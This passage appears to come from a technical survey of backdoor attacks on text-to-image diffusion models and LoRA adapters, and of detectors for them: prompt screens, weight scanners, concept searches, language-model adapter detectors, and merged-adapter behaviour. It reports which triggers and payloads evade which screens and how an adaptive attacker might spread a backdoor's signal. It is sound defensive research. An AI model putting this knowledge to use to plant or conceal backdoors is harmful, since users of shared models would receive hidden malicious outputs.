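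UFID, a screen by Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), needs only the generated images. It adds random phrases to the prompt, generates four images and measures how similar they are. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the result as a graph that links every pair of images, with each link weighted by their similarity. UFID flags the prompt if the images stay nearly the same despite the changes in wording.

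### Why a partial change escapes them

Both screens assume that the trigger determines the output, so changing the other words makes little difference. Zhai, Li and colleagues call this trigger dominance in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025). The assumption holds if the payload replaces the whole picture, but fails if the trigger changes one element and the other words still control the rest.

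*Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with EvilEdit, which edits a base model's weights directly. In the paper's example, "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, but the zebra still walks among people as the prompt requests. The attention maps look much like those of a harmless prompt, so they give T2IShield little to detect. Adding a random phrase changes the scene as usual, so UFID measures normal variety.

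Zhai and colleagues found the same difference in the network's internal activity. Removing an ordinary word barely changed that activity when the prompt contained a look-alike letter or a *VillanDiffusion* trigger, but did change it when the prompt contained a BadT2I or EvilEdit trigger.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, UFID detected every *VillanDiffusion* prompt but only 7.1 percent of prompts for the personalisation attack, which replaces a single object, and 3.2 percent for EvilEdit. T2IShield detected 85.3 percent of prompts for *VillanDiffusion*, 14.7 percent for the personalisation attack and 33.0 percent for EvilEdit.

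These screens can catch triggers that are ordinary words. One of the *VillanDiffusion* triggers in the T2IShield experiment was "kitty", and the simple test caught 95 percent of the prompts that contained it, because the payload changed the whole picture. Ordinary-word triggers are harder to catch when they make a limited change, such as adding a logo to a shirt.

### Checking a prompt word by word

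Xu and colleagues designed their own screen, GrainPS, to look for a trigger's effect on individual objects. Given "a cool car near a house", it identifies "car" and "house" as objects and pairs each word of the prompt with each of them. It then compares the keys and values that the cross-attention layers compute for the pair with those for the object alone. For "cool" and "car", the score is

score = s_attention("cool car", "car") − s_BERT("cool car", "car")

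where s is the similarity between the two phrases. BERT is a separate language model that supplies a normal value for comparison. This correction is necessary because some harmless words change an object's meaning a lot. A "motorcycle store", for example, is quite different from a "store".

A low score means the word changes the object more than its ordinary meaning would explain. GrainPS counts the low scores for each word, giving double weight to neighbouring words, and flags the prompt if the count passes a limit. It also identifies the word as the probable trigger. The method resembles the similarity probe that Lyu and colleagues proposed for "cool car", but it takes the phrases from a real prompt, so nobody has to guess which ones to compare.

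NaviT2I, the screen by Zhai and colleagues, measures what happens when a word disappears. It replaces one token at a time with a blank, skipping common function words such as "a" and "on", and records how much the activity in the U-Net changes. For token k, it calculates

Vₖ = change in U-Net activity / change in the text embedding

NaviT2I then scores how much one word stands out by comparing the largest of these values with the average of the lower ones. It flags the prompt if this score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for a set of harmless prompts. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, as the team assumes, this threshold alone flags about 11.5 percent of them.

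NaviT2I is fast because it uses only the first denoising step. Zhai and colleagues argue mathematically that the prompt has most of its influence at the start, when the image is mostly noise. They also switched prompts partway through generation, and the image followed the earlier prompt even when that prompt had controlled fewer steps. An average prompt in their test had about six words to check, so the screen needed seven passes through the U-Net and took 1.2 seconds. T2IShield took 7.4 seconds, and UFID took 33 seconds.

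*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) leaves the prompt unchanged and instead scales the cross-attention scores, which measure how well image positions match the prompt's tokens. The method multiplies these scores by a series of factors before the softmax. Larger factors make each position depend more on its best-matching tokens, and smaller factors spread the influence more evenly. Triggered and harmless prompts respond differently to this scaling, so the method records how the network's response shifts across layers and denoising steps.

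### Comparing the picture with the request

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the image shows what the prompt requested. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A second model that can interpret images lists the objects in the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. If "a photo of a cool car" produces a cat, comparing the prompt's objects with the image's shows that the car is missing and that a cat was added.

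Mismatches like this are common even without a backdoor, since image models often add a tree or leave something out. Flagging every mismatch gave an average false alarm rate of 93 percent. BlackMirror therefore removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates new images and checks whether the mismatch persists. An accidental mismatch usually disappears, while a payload should return as long as the trigger remains in the prompt. With five images per check, the false alarm rate fell to 15.1 percent on average, and the detection rate over eight attack settings was 95.4 percent. Separate checks cover added patches and changes of style.

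The false alarm rates behind these averages range from zero for the personalisation attack to 28 percent for *VillanDiffusion* and one of the style attacks. Li and colleagues write that false alarms stayed below 5 percent where the payload replaced an object, but their results show 14.3 percent for BadT2I and 10.3 percent for EvilEdit. The individual rates are also imprecise. A rate of 10.34 percent is impossible with the 100 harmless prompts described in the setup, but it fits 3 out of 29.

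The BlackMirror experiments did not include the "cool car" or PoisonLoRA attacks. In principle, the method could detect both, since it would flag a cat in place of a car and perhaps a recurring logo. But adapters are supposed to add things that the prompt doesn't mention. An adapter for a cartoon character draws the same hair and costume every time, and BlackMirror could flag them as a payload unless it is given the adapter's advertised purpose.

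### Results on backdoored adapters

The most relevant comparison is in an appendix by Liu and Zhang, who tested several screens on 15 attack settings. For each backdoored model, they ran every screen on the same 500 triggered and 500 harmless prompts. They set the thresholds using 1,000 other harmless prompts. They did not test T2IShield, UFID or BlackMirror.

The table shows the detection rate for selected attacks, with the false alarm rate in brackets.

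| Attack | NaviT2I | GrainPS | Attention scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter that replaces the whole prompt | 100% (11.4%) | 58.2% (10.6%) | 94.4% (9.6%) |
| MasqLoRA objects, the "cool car" type | 52.4% (11.2%) | 12.4% (12.4%) | 17.8% (8.2%) |
| MasqLoRA styles | 94.6% (9.6%) | 89.0% (15.6%) | 23.6% (10.2%) |
| PoisonLoRA, ordinary word | 4.2% (7.6%) | 35.0% (18.2%) | 33.6% (5.6%) |
| PoisonLoRA, secret string | 47.0% (12.0%) | 32.2% (12.0%) | 21.6% (7.2%) |
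| EvilEdit | 32.2% (9.6%) | 20.2% (9.8%) | 34.2% (9.4%) |
| Meaning of a scene | 27.6% (11.2%) | 2.4% (9.6%) | 18.2% (7.8%) |
| Average of all 15 settings | 68.1% (10.3%) | 36.9% (11.1%) | 52.2% (8.4%) |

On "cool car" prompts, GrainPS flagged triggered and harmless prompts equally often, so its warnings did not help identify triggered prompts. NaviT2I did worse on the ordinary-word version of PoisonLoRA, where it flagged fewer triggered prompts than harmless ones. A likely reason is the activation word, which Liu and Zhang included in the harmless prompts for adapters. Removing that word takes away the advertised style and causes a large internal change, which may mask the change from losing one logo.

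GrainPS probably scores low on scenes for a different reason. The trigger is a combination, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, but GrainPS examines only two words at a time, so no pair contains the complete scene.

Some ordinary-word triggers are easier to catch. NaviT2I flagged 94.6 percent of triggered prompts for the MasqLoRA style adapter, and GrainPS flagged 89 percent. In the original style adapters, the trigger was "high-quality", a phrase that normally changes a picture only slightly. If such a phrase controls the main content, removing it has an unusually large effect. NaviT2I also caught every prompt for the personalisation attack, whose payload replaces only one object, so a trigger that changes only part of a picture can still be caught.

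Liu and Zhang also tested both versions of *Dynamic Attention Analysis*, a later method from the T2IShield team. One version caught every prompt in which a look-alike letter triggers a backdoor that replaces the whole prompt, but only 2.6 percent of those in which the backdoor changes a single attribute, such as the style. Neither version caught more than 10.6 percent of prompts on any MasqLoRA or PoisonLoRA adapter.

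### How far these numbers can be trusted

Liu and Zhang were promoting a rival method, a scanner that examines an adapter's weights, so they stood to benefit if existing screens scored low. But their results for NaviT2I mostly agree with those of its inventors. Both teams report AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt, and a value of 50 percent is no better than guessing.

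| Attack | NaviT2I's own AUROC | AUROC measured by Liu and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter that replaces the whole prompt | 99.9% | 100% |
| *VillanDiffusion*, one-token trigger | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Personalisation | 99.8% | 100% |
| BadT2I, sentence as trigger | 89.7% | 91.0% |
| EvilEdit | 85.5% | 73.4% |

This suggests that Liu and Zhang ran NaviT2I properly, which makes its low results on adapters more believable. On the ordinary-word PoisonLoRA adapter, they measured an AUROC of 50.0 percent, which is chance level, so a different threshold would not have helped.

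The results for GrainPS disagree much more. Xu and colleagues reported detection rates of 90.6 percent on EvilEdit and 94.5 percent on look-alike letters, but Liu and Zhang later measured 20.2 and 58.2 percent. A stricter threshold in the later test can't explain the gap for look-alike letters, because it would also have reduced false alarms. Liu and Zhang measured a false alarm rate of 10.6 percent, while the precision reported by Xu and colleagues implies a rate of about 0.9 percent. The two teams used different backdoored models and prompts, and one of them may have run the method incorrectly or with unsuitable settings.

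The BlackMirror comparison doesn't settle the matter, because Li and colleagues seem to have copied the figures for GrainPS on EvilEdit. Their precision and recall match those in the original GrainPS paper to the last digit.

Liu and Zhang's own experiments also gave conflicting results. For their main test, they built 120 backdoored adapters per attack and gave each adapter one triggered prompt. NaviT2I caught 96.7 percent of the "cool car" type in this test but 52.4 percent in the appendix, and GrainPS caught 94.2 percent but 12.4 percent in the appendix. Overall false alarm rates were higher in the main test, at 26.1 percent for NaviT2I and 18.5 percent for GrainPS, but this explains only part of the difference.

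The activation word may account for some of the rest. Liu and Zhang give it as the reason their own method, adapted to screen prompts, did worst on MasqLoRA in the appendix. The choice of adapter may matter too. Each detection rate in the appendix equals a whole number of cases out of 500, so they apparently tested only one model per attack. A single unusual "cool car" adapter could have lowered the scores.

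NaviT2I's poor result on ordinary-word PoisonLoRA triggers is better supported. It caught 4.2 percent of them in the appendix and 1.7 percent in the main test, which covered 120 adapters. GrainPS caught 35.0 percent in the appendix and 3.3 percent in the main test. The evidence that these two screens miss an added logo or link is therefore stronger than the evidence that they miss "cool car".

### Why a screen cannot clear an adapter

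A screen checks one prompt at a time, so it cannot show whether an adapter is safe before someone types the trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, even a perfect screen has only a 4.9 percent chance of finding it in 500 ordinary prompts, as calculated earlier.

False alarms make warnings weak evidence against an adapter. Suppose again that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and that NaviT2I performs at its average rates from the appendix. Out of 10,000 prompts, it would flag about 1,030 clean prompts and an average of 0.7 prompts with the trigger. A platform that blocked every flagged prompt would annoy many users, and one that removed every adapter with a warning would soon remove most of its adapters, including clean ones. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers.

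The platform could instead collect the flagged prompts for each adapter and look for words that recur. This might work for "cool car", because NaviT2I flagged prompts with that type of trigger almost five times as often as harmless ones. It would not work for the PoisonLoRA logo, because its triggered prompts produced fewer warnings than harmless ones.

Screening is more promising against secret strings on a hosted service, because the service receives the string when a customer uses it. NaviT2I detected 47 percent of such prompts, though a blocked customer could reword the rest of the prompt and try again. People who run the model on their own computers can switch the screening off.

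A screen that correctly flags a prompt can also identify the trigger word. Liu and Zhang used NaviT2I and GrainPS to pick the most suspicious word from prompts known to contain triggers. On the "cool car" type, NaviT2I picked a correct word for all 120 adapters and GrainPS for 95.8 percent. An inspector could then generate pictures with and without that word to confirm the backdoor. On ordinary-word PoisonLoRA adapters, the two screens found the word in only 6.7 and 7.5 percent of cases.

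## Scanning an adapter's weights for hidden triggers

TokenScanner, Liu and Zhang's weight scanner, tries every token in the text encoder's vocabulary. This avoids the main limitation of Lyu and colleagues' similarity probe, which required someone to guess which phrases to compare. TokenScanner compares the adapter with a set of harmless ones, but it needs no examples of backdoored adapters and generates no pictures.

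### Why a repeated word leaves a mark

Training changes an adapter's weights a little after each example. Take one of the matrices that compute keys or values in cross-attention, and let hᵢ be the embedding of the trigger word in training example i. Let δᵢ be the gradient, which gives the direction in which a change to the layer's output would increase the error. Training steps in the opposite direction, so the trigger word contributes the adjustment

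−η δᵢ hᵢᵀ

where η sets the size of the step. The embedding varies slightly with the words around it. Liu and Zhang therefore split it into a part h̄ that is the same in every prompt and a remainder εᵢ that differs. Over n examples, the adjustments add up to

ΔW ≈ −η (Σ δᵢ) h̄ᵀ − η Σ δᵢ εᵢᵀ

The remainders point in different directions and partly cancel, while h̄ is the same every time. The first term therefore dominates, and the adapter's effect on a word with embedding h is roughly

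ΔW h ≈ −η (Σ δᵢ)(h̄ · h)

The effect is larger for words whose embeddings align more closely with h̄, so the trigger should be at or near the top of the list.

The argument also requires the gradients to point in similar directions. In a backdoor they mostly do, because every triggered example pushes the model towards the same payload. A word like "photo" may appear in just as many captions, but it accompanies many different pictures, so its gradients partly cancel. Training adjusts the two thin matrices B and A separately, not ΔW itself, but the conclusion should still hold because each adjustment to A adds multiples of the word's embedding to A's rows, and A determines which words the adapter reacts to.

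Liu and Zhang checked the prediction by varying the share of training prompts that contained the trigger, using one example per attack. As the share rose, the trigger generally moved towards the top of the vocabulary ranking.

The derivation also applies to legitimate activation words. Such a word appears in most of a harmless adapter's training captions and leaves the same kind of mark in the weights as a backdoor trigger, so the scanner needs harmless adapters for comparison.

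### An example with three words

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers instead of 768, and that "sportswear" had the embedding (1, 0). Ten training examples contain the word, and each one pushes the key for "sportswear" by (0.3, 0.4). Together they push it by (3, 4), which gives the rank-one update

ΔW_K = (3, 4)ᵀ (1, 0)

For any word, this update multiplies the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, by the first number of the word's embedding. Suppose the update to the value matrix multiplies a vector of length 2 by the same number. The word's score is the product of the two responses.

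| Word | Embedding | Key response | Value response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sportswear | (1, 0) | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| tracksuit | (0.8, 0.6) | 4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| bridge | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trigger scores highest, its neighbour "tracksuit" also scores highly although it never appeared in training, and the unrelated word scores zero. If "sportswear" had appeared in one example instead of ten, both responses would be a tenth as large and the score would be 0.1. A real adapter learns from many other words at the same time, so a response that small could easily go unnoticed among theirs.

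### From word scores to a verdict

TokenScanner puts each token into four short templates, such as "a photo of" and "a landscape containing" followed by the token. For the U-Net, the token's score is

S(w) = median of ‖ΔW_K h‖ · ‖ΔW_V h‖

over all templates and cross-attention layers. The median keeps one unusual layer or template from deciding the result. For the text encoder, the score is the distance between the token's embedding with the adapter and its embedding in the base model, again as a median over the templates.

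Without templates, the scanner caught only 58.6 percent of the backdoored adapters, probably because a token has a different embedding on its own than in a sentence. Using just one template raised the detection rate to 95 percent.

The next step turns about 49,000 token scores into one number per adapter. For the U-Net, Liu and Zhang use

ratio = sum of the 5 highest scores / sum of the 20 highest scores

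If the top 20 tokens all score the same, the ratio is 0.25. If the top five score 10 each and the next fifteen score 2 each, it is 50/80, or about 0.63. A high ratio means the adapter reacts to a few words much more than to the rest of the top 20. The scanner uses five tokens instead of one because a trigger such as "fashion" also raises the score of "fashionable". For the text encoder, the adapter's score is the largest shift of any token.

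These numbers have different scales, so the scanner converts each into a percentile among harmless adapters that change the same parts of the model. An adapter that changes both parts gets the higher of its two percentiles. Before the test, Liu and Zhang set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the harmless adapters' results. The scanner will therefore flag about one harmless adapter in ten. It also lists the highest-scoring tokens as candidate triggers.

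### Results on 1,680 adapters

The test used 840 backdoored adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 120 for each of seven attack settings, and 840 popular adapters from public sharing sites. The scanner flagged 811 of the backdoored adapters (96.55 percent) and 92 of the public ones (10.95 percent). The top five candidates included at least one trigger token for 99.4 percent of the backdoored adapters.

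| Attack | Flagged | Trigger token ranked first | Trigger token in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA objects, the "cool car" type | 100% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA styles | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, ordinary word | 95.8% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret string | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *VillanDiffusion* | 80.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| Look-alike letters, two versions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

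Scanning took about 0.4 seconds for an adapter that changes only the U-Net and 3.4 seconds if the text encoder was included, not counting the time to load the model and prepare the embeddings.

The result for PoisonLoRA with an ordinary-word trigger is the most striking, because the prompt screens NaviT2I and GrainPS missed almost all of these adapters even when the prompt contained the trigger. An added logo changes the image only slightly, but the adapter must react strongly to "sportswear" to produce it, and the scanner measures that reaction directly.

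The 240 adapters with look-alike letters as triggers inflate the average detection rate somewhat. Without them, it is 95.2 percent. A character filter stops these triggers anyway, and Liu and Zhang had to convert the attack to adapters themselves. The full set of 840 adapters also has at most 39 different triggers, so the test covers far fewer words than adapters.

Liu and Zhang made the backdoored adapters themselves, but the harmless ones came from the public, so the scanner might have been separating the two groups by a side effect of the training method. To check this, they trained 120 harmless adapters for each attack except the secret-string one, using the same settings but no backdoor. The scanner flagged none of them, which is good evidence that it reacts to the backdoor rather than the training method. They left out the secret-string attack because it edits existing weights and has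 no training run to imitate.

Some of the 92 false alarms could in principle be real, since the test counts every popular public adapter as harmless.

### Where the signal spreads or drowns

The scanner missed 24 of the 120 *VillanDiffusion* adapters, although it ranked a trigger token in the top five for 118 of the 120. In the missed adapters, the trigger did not stand out enough from the next tokens to lift the ratio over the threshold. Using the highest single score instead of the ratio caught all 120. Liu and Zhang rejected this option because scores also grow with the amount of training data, so the better result might have come from *VillanDiffusion*'s large training set.

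In the smaller test on two newer image models, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, the secret string "pass=9071" caused a different problem because its signal spread over more than 900 tokens. When hundreds of tokens score highly, the top 20 don't stand out from those just below them, and the ratio falls towards 0.25, as it would if the adapter had no link to particular words. Comparing the top 1,000 tokens with the top 4,000 restored the detection rate to 100 percent, but Liu and Zhang chose this setting for a backdoor they already knew about. An inspector could run the scan with several settings, but each would produce its own false alarms. The other triggers in this test were the artificial word "sks" and two look-alike letters, so there are no results for everyday words on the newer models.

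Liu and Zhang also adapted the scanner to check individual prompts. This version, TS-I, scores each word in the context of its sentence and flags the prompt if the highest score exceeds that of 95 percent of harmless prompts. It also works on full models, once an inspector subtracts the base model's weights. Across the same 15 attack settings as the rival screens, TS-I caught an average of 95.9 percent of triggered prompts, with 3.65 percent false alarms, and took about a millisecond per prompt.

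Its weakest results were on MasqLoRA, at 69.0 percent for objects and 75.6 percent for styles. The harmless prompts contained the adapter's activation word, which produces a strong reaction and so raises the threshold. A trigger that produces a similar reaction then no longer stands out. NaviT2I did better on the style adapter, but with twice as many false alarms. The vocabulary scan has less trouble with activation words because it compares the adapter with other adapters, most of which presumably have activation words too.

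### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the adapters in the test were backdoored, so about 90 percent of the alarms were correct. On a sharing site, backdoored adapters are presumably much rarer. If a fraction π of all adapters has a backdoor, the share of alarms that are real is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false alarm rate. Nobody knows π. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 adapters, 100 then have a backdoor and the scanner catches about 97 of them, but it also flags about 10,940 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only one alarm in 114 is real.

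A stricter threshold helps less than one might hope.

| Threshold | Backdoored adapters caught | False alarm rate | Real alarms, if 1 adapter in 1,000 is backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85th percentile | 96.7% | 14.5% | 1 in 151 |
| 90th percentile | 96.55% | 10.95% | 1 in 114 |
| 95th percentile | 84.3% | 5.2% | 1 in 63 |

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half of the alarms to be real. Liu and Zhang had 200 reference adapters, too few to estimate the threshold that would achieve this rate. Even if 1 adapter in 100 had a backdoor, only 1 alarm in 12 would be real at the original threshold.

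A platform therefore can't remove adapters based on an alarm alone, but it can test the candidate words. For each of the five candidates, a moderator could generate five pictures with the adapter and five with the base model alone, which makes 50 pictures per flagged adapter. Testing the example's roughly 11,000 flagged adapters would take a little over six days on a graphics processor that produces one picture per second. Scanning all 100,000 adapters would take about four days, whereas the image-based search by Chen and colleagues needed more than a day for a single adapter.

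The platform could also test the top five candidates of every adapter, regardless of the verdict. This would take about 58 days on one processor, but several machines could share the work. It might let moderators find the *VillanDiffusion* backdoors that the threshold missed.

Some backdoors, like the one in the phishing adapter described earlier, rarely work without the activation word, so the test prompts should include that word if the inspector knows it. The activation word itself will often be among the candidates, and it is no cause for concern if it produces a picture in the advertised style. A candidate may also be only a fragment of the trigger, since Liu and Zhang count finding any token of a longer trigger as a success. This matters less because most fragments activate the payload by themselves. Liu and Zhang did not measure how many real backdoors the picture test would confirm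 or how many false alarms it would clear, and the usefulness of the whole procedure depends on those rates.

### Rare triggers, phrases and sentence structures

According to the derivation, a trigger that appears in few training examples leaves a weak mark. But an attacker can only reduce the repetitions so far, because the backdoor needs them to work, as Jang and colleagues found when they poisoned only 1 percent of the pictures. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a similar limit in an adapter for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor worked in at most 1.7 percent of cases with ten or fewer poisoned examples, and in over 90 percent with 23 or more (about 4 percent of the training data). A model with 7 billion parameters, however, learned the backdoor reliably from 15 or fewer. If large image models also need less repetition, their backdoors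 may be harder to find by this method. Liu and Zhang trained their adapters with the attacks' original settings and report no detection rates for rarer triggers.

The scanner also flagged all 120 secret-string adapters, even though their backdoors involve no training examples and therefore no repetition. It detected them because the edit changes the string's keys and values, which the scanner measures.

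Phrases are harder to detect because the scan inserts one token at a time. It catches "cool car" because "cool" alone gets an unusual response, but it could miss a backdoor that reacts only to two words together. Scanning all 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens would take about two days per adapter if each pair took as long as a single token does now. That is too slow for routine use but feasible for one suspicious file.

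No one has tried the vocabulary scan on triggers made of sentence structure or meaning, and its four fixed templates would rarely reproduce them. TS-I caught every prompt containing either kind of trigger, with false alarm rates of 2.4 percent for the rare sentence structure and 5.0 percent for the scene with the cat and the butterfly. Those backdoors were in full models, and the test prompts already contained the trigger. The results show that such triggers also leave traces in the weights, but an inspector has to supply a sentence that reveals them.

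TS-I is fast enough to search for such a sentence, although Liu and Zhang did not try this. By the earlier calculation, an inspector would need about 30,000 ordinary prompts to find a trigger that appears in one of every 10,000, and TS-I could score that many in half a minute. At its average false alarm rate, it would flag about 1,100 harmless prompts along with the three or so that contain the trigger. The inspector could then generate pictures from only the highest-scoring prompts.

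Their experiments also leave out attackers who know how the scanner works, and backdoors that need two adapters loaded together. An attacker who knows the scanner might spread the backdoor's response over many tokens, as in the case of "pass=9071", because this lowers the ratio. That would probably make the backdoor easier to set off by accident, since it would react to hundreds of words.

### Searching for what an adapter has learned

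Researchers have also tried to find out what an adapter was trained to draw, whether or not it has a backdoor. Liu and Zhang describe an early example, *Uncovering Activation Keys in the Dark* by Sharma and colleagues (2025). Its method searches for the words that bring out an adapter's learned content by repeatedly generating pictures, which takes a lot of computing time.

Sharma also helped develop SCOPE, a faster method that uses the weights to choose which prompts to turn into images (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*). A matrix such as ΔW can be split into independent directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix responds to inputs along it. SCOPE keeps the two directions with the largest singular values in each layer it examines and scores words by how well they line up with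 both. It can join up to three tokens into a word, so it can find names that aren't in the vocabulary. It then combines high-scoring words into prompts, keeps the best ones and varies them over 100 rounds.

SCOPE generates pictures only for the shortlisted prompts, five with the adapter and five with the base model for each prompt. It drops prompts whose adapter pictures vary more than the base model's, then picks the one whose adapter pictures most resemble those of the other prompts while differing from the base model's. For an adapter of the video-game character Chun-Li, the chosen prompt contained "chunli" several times among unrelated words.

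Qiu and colleagues measured the average distance between the pictures and reference images of the hidden subject, where 0 is a perfect match. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SCOPE scored 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best competing method that also had no information about the subject. When they replaced the two strongest directions with random ones, the distance rose to 0.334, so the weights contain useful information about what the adapter learned.

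SCOPE still works to some extent when the activation word is a meaningless string. The average distance rose from 0.129 to 0.252, which is within the 0.3 limit the team uses for a match. Qiu and colleagues also tested a creator who knows about the method and trains the adapter to spread its response over more directions. Only 4.0 percent of the adapters that could still draw their subject escaped detection. The published percentages are consistent with one escape among 25 adapters, in which case the true rate could be well above 10 percent. Still, the experiment directly tests a weight-based search against an attacker who adapts to it, and TokenScanner lacks such a test.

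The results don't directly apply to backdoors. SCOPE returns the one concept that dominates an adapter, and the team tested it on people, cartoon characters and styles. In a backdoored adapter, the dominant concept may well be the advertised one, so SCOPE could correctly return a car and miss the cat. It suits adapters whose main content differs from what their page describes. Qiu and colleagues warn that a search that finds nothing does not show that an adapter is harmless.

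Other tools, such as PAIA, the method in *What Lurks Within?* (2025), only check whether a model has learned a concept that the inspector names in advance. This is useful for checking a list of forbidden subjects, but it can't find a payload that nobody has thought of.

### Detectors for language-model adapters

Several teams have built similar tools for language models. Some report better results than TokenScanner, but on easier tests.

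Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarise an adapter in 20 numbers. They calculate five statistics for each of four matrices from one attention layer, including the largest singular value, its share of the total, and how evenly the rest is distributed. They reason that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should concentrate the weight change in a few directions. A standard statistical classifier then learns to separate harmless from backdoored adapters.

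The scan made no errors on 50 harmless and 50 backdoored test adapters for each of three language models. But zero false alarms among 50 harmless adapters is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6 percent. If 1 adapter in 1,000 were backdoored, a 5 percent rate would produce about 50 false alarms for each correct detection.

The classifier was also tested on the same two triggers that appeared in its 100 backdoored training adapters, the letters "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained the harmless adapters themselves, whereas TokenScanner was run on hundreds of adapters made by strangers. They also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. Unlike TokenScanner, their classifier needs labelled examples of backdoored adapters and gives no candidate trigger words, so a moderator would have no prompt to use to check an alarm.

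*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* instead tests an adapter's behaviour with about 20 opening phrases. The trigger was a citation of one internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", but citations of other RFCs worked 96 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for citations of other authorities. The detector therefore separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the clean ones even without the exact trigger. When the researchers removed every phrase with "RFC", the detector missed four or five of the 30. They tested only four clean adapters, so the false alarm rate is practically unknown. In image adapters, neighbours of the trigger similarly activate the payload.

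Other detectors depend on features that image models lack. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) measures the direction in a language model's internal activity that is linked to refusing requests. Five backdoored adapters for Llama-3.1-8B shifted this direction much more than one clean adapter did. Stable Diffusion does not refuse requests, so it has no obvious equivalent. Microsoft's scanner, presented in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), is for full language models. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it first gets the model to repeat text memorised from training, which often includes the trigger, and then ranks suspicious fragments. Like TokenScanner, it produces a ranked list of candidates, but an image model produces no text for it to search.

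The security company CrowdStrike also announced a detector in November 2026. The summary of its *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* describes a "two-stage approach" to finding backdoored models before deployment, but doesn't specify a model family or give error rates. The summary is a vendor's account of its own work, and it doesn't show that the approach works on image adapters.

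## Adapters that are merged or loaded together

The scans described so far examine one adapter at a time, but people often use several together, such as one for a cartoon character and one for a watercolour style. A backdoor in one adapter can survive when it is combined with others. Researchers have also built backdoors that work only when two adapters are combined, so neither file does anything unusual alone.

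### How users combine adapters

When a user loads two adapters, the software adds both weight changes to the base model:

W′ = W + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂

The user sets the strengths α₁ and α₂ separately, and each additional adapter adds another term. Users can also merge adapters by saving the sum α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ as a new file. If the originals have ranks 8 and 16, a file of rank 24 can hold their sum exactly. The merged file has the same format as any other adapter and produces the same pictures as the two originals loaded together.

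Merging seems to be common. Chen and colleagues cite a Civitai search for "lora merge" that returned 20,802 results, though some of those pages may only mention merging.

The adapters' weight changes add up, but their combined effect on the picture is not the sum of their separate effects. This is because the U-Net applies functions between its matrix multiplications whose output is not proportional to their input, such as the softmax in cross-attention. Suppose one such function outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. If each of two adapters raises the input by 0.6, neither has any effect alone, but together they raise it to 1.2 and the function outputs 0.2. Other interactions weaken an effect. Testing each file alone therefore cannot establish how the files behave together.

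### Several backdoored adapters at once

Lyu and colleagues loaded up to four of their MasqLoRA adapters, the "cool car" type, at the same time on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Adapters loaded | Objects: attack success rate | Objects: CLIP score | Styles: attack success rate | Styles: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
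| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

Every adapter in this test had a backdoor, and the backdoors mostly survived. This shows that several backdoors can coexist, but the test did not cover a single backdoored adapter combined with harmless ones, which is presumably the more common case.

Users would probably not keep some of these combinations. With four style adapters, the CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell by 7.2 points, meaning the pictures matched their prompts much less well. Lyu and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicts between the styles. They give no scores for four harmless adapters, so the drop may have little to do with the backdoors.

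### Merging with a harmless adapter

Chen and colleagues tested a poisoned copy of the popular oil-paint adapter after merging it with a benign adapter for anime characters. The table shows how often the phishing link appeared when the prompt contained the trigger, depending on which activation words the prompt also contained.

| Weight of poisoned to benign adapter | No activation word | Poisoned adapter's word | Benign adapter's word | Both words |
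|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.66 | 82.8% | 98.6% | 87.6% | 98.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.0% | 97.6% | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| 1 : 1.5 | 29.4% | 75.2% | 21.8% | 72.8% |

When the adapters were merged at equal weight, the backdoor barely weakened for users who typed the poisoned adapter's activation word. When the benign adapter had 1.5 times the weight, the attack's success rate fell to 73–75 percent with that word and 22–29 percent without it. Chen and colleagues write that activating both styles restores the attack, but the benign adapter's word made no difference at this ratio. People who want both styles will usually type both words, so they remain exposed.

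The activation words mattered less for the sexual payload, which a secret string triggers. It succeeded in 80 to 87 percent of cases when the adapters had equal weight and in 46 to 53 percent when the benign adapter had more weight. Without the trigger, the merged adapters never drew the link but produced sexual images in 4 to 10 percent of cases.

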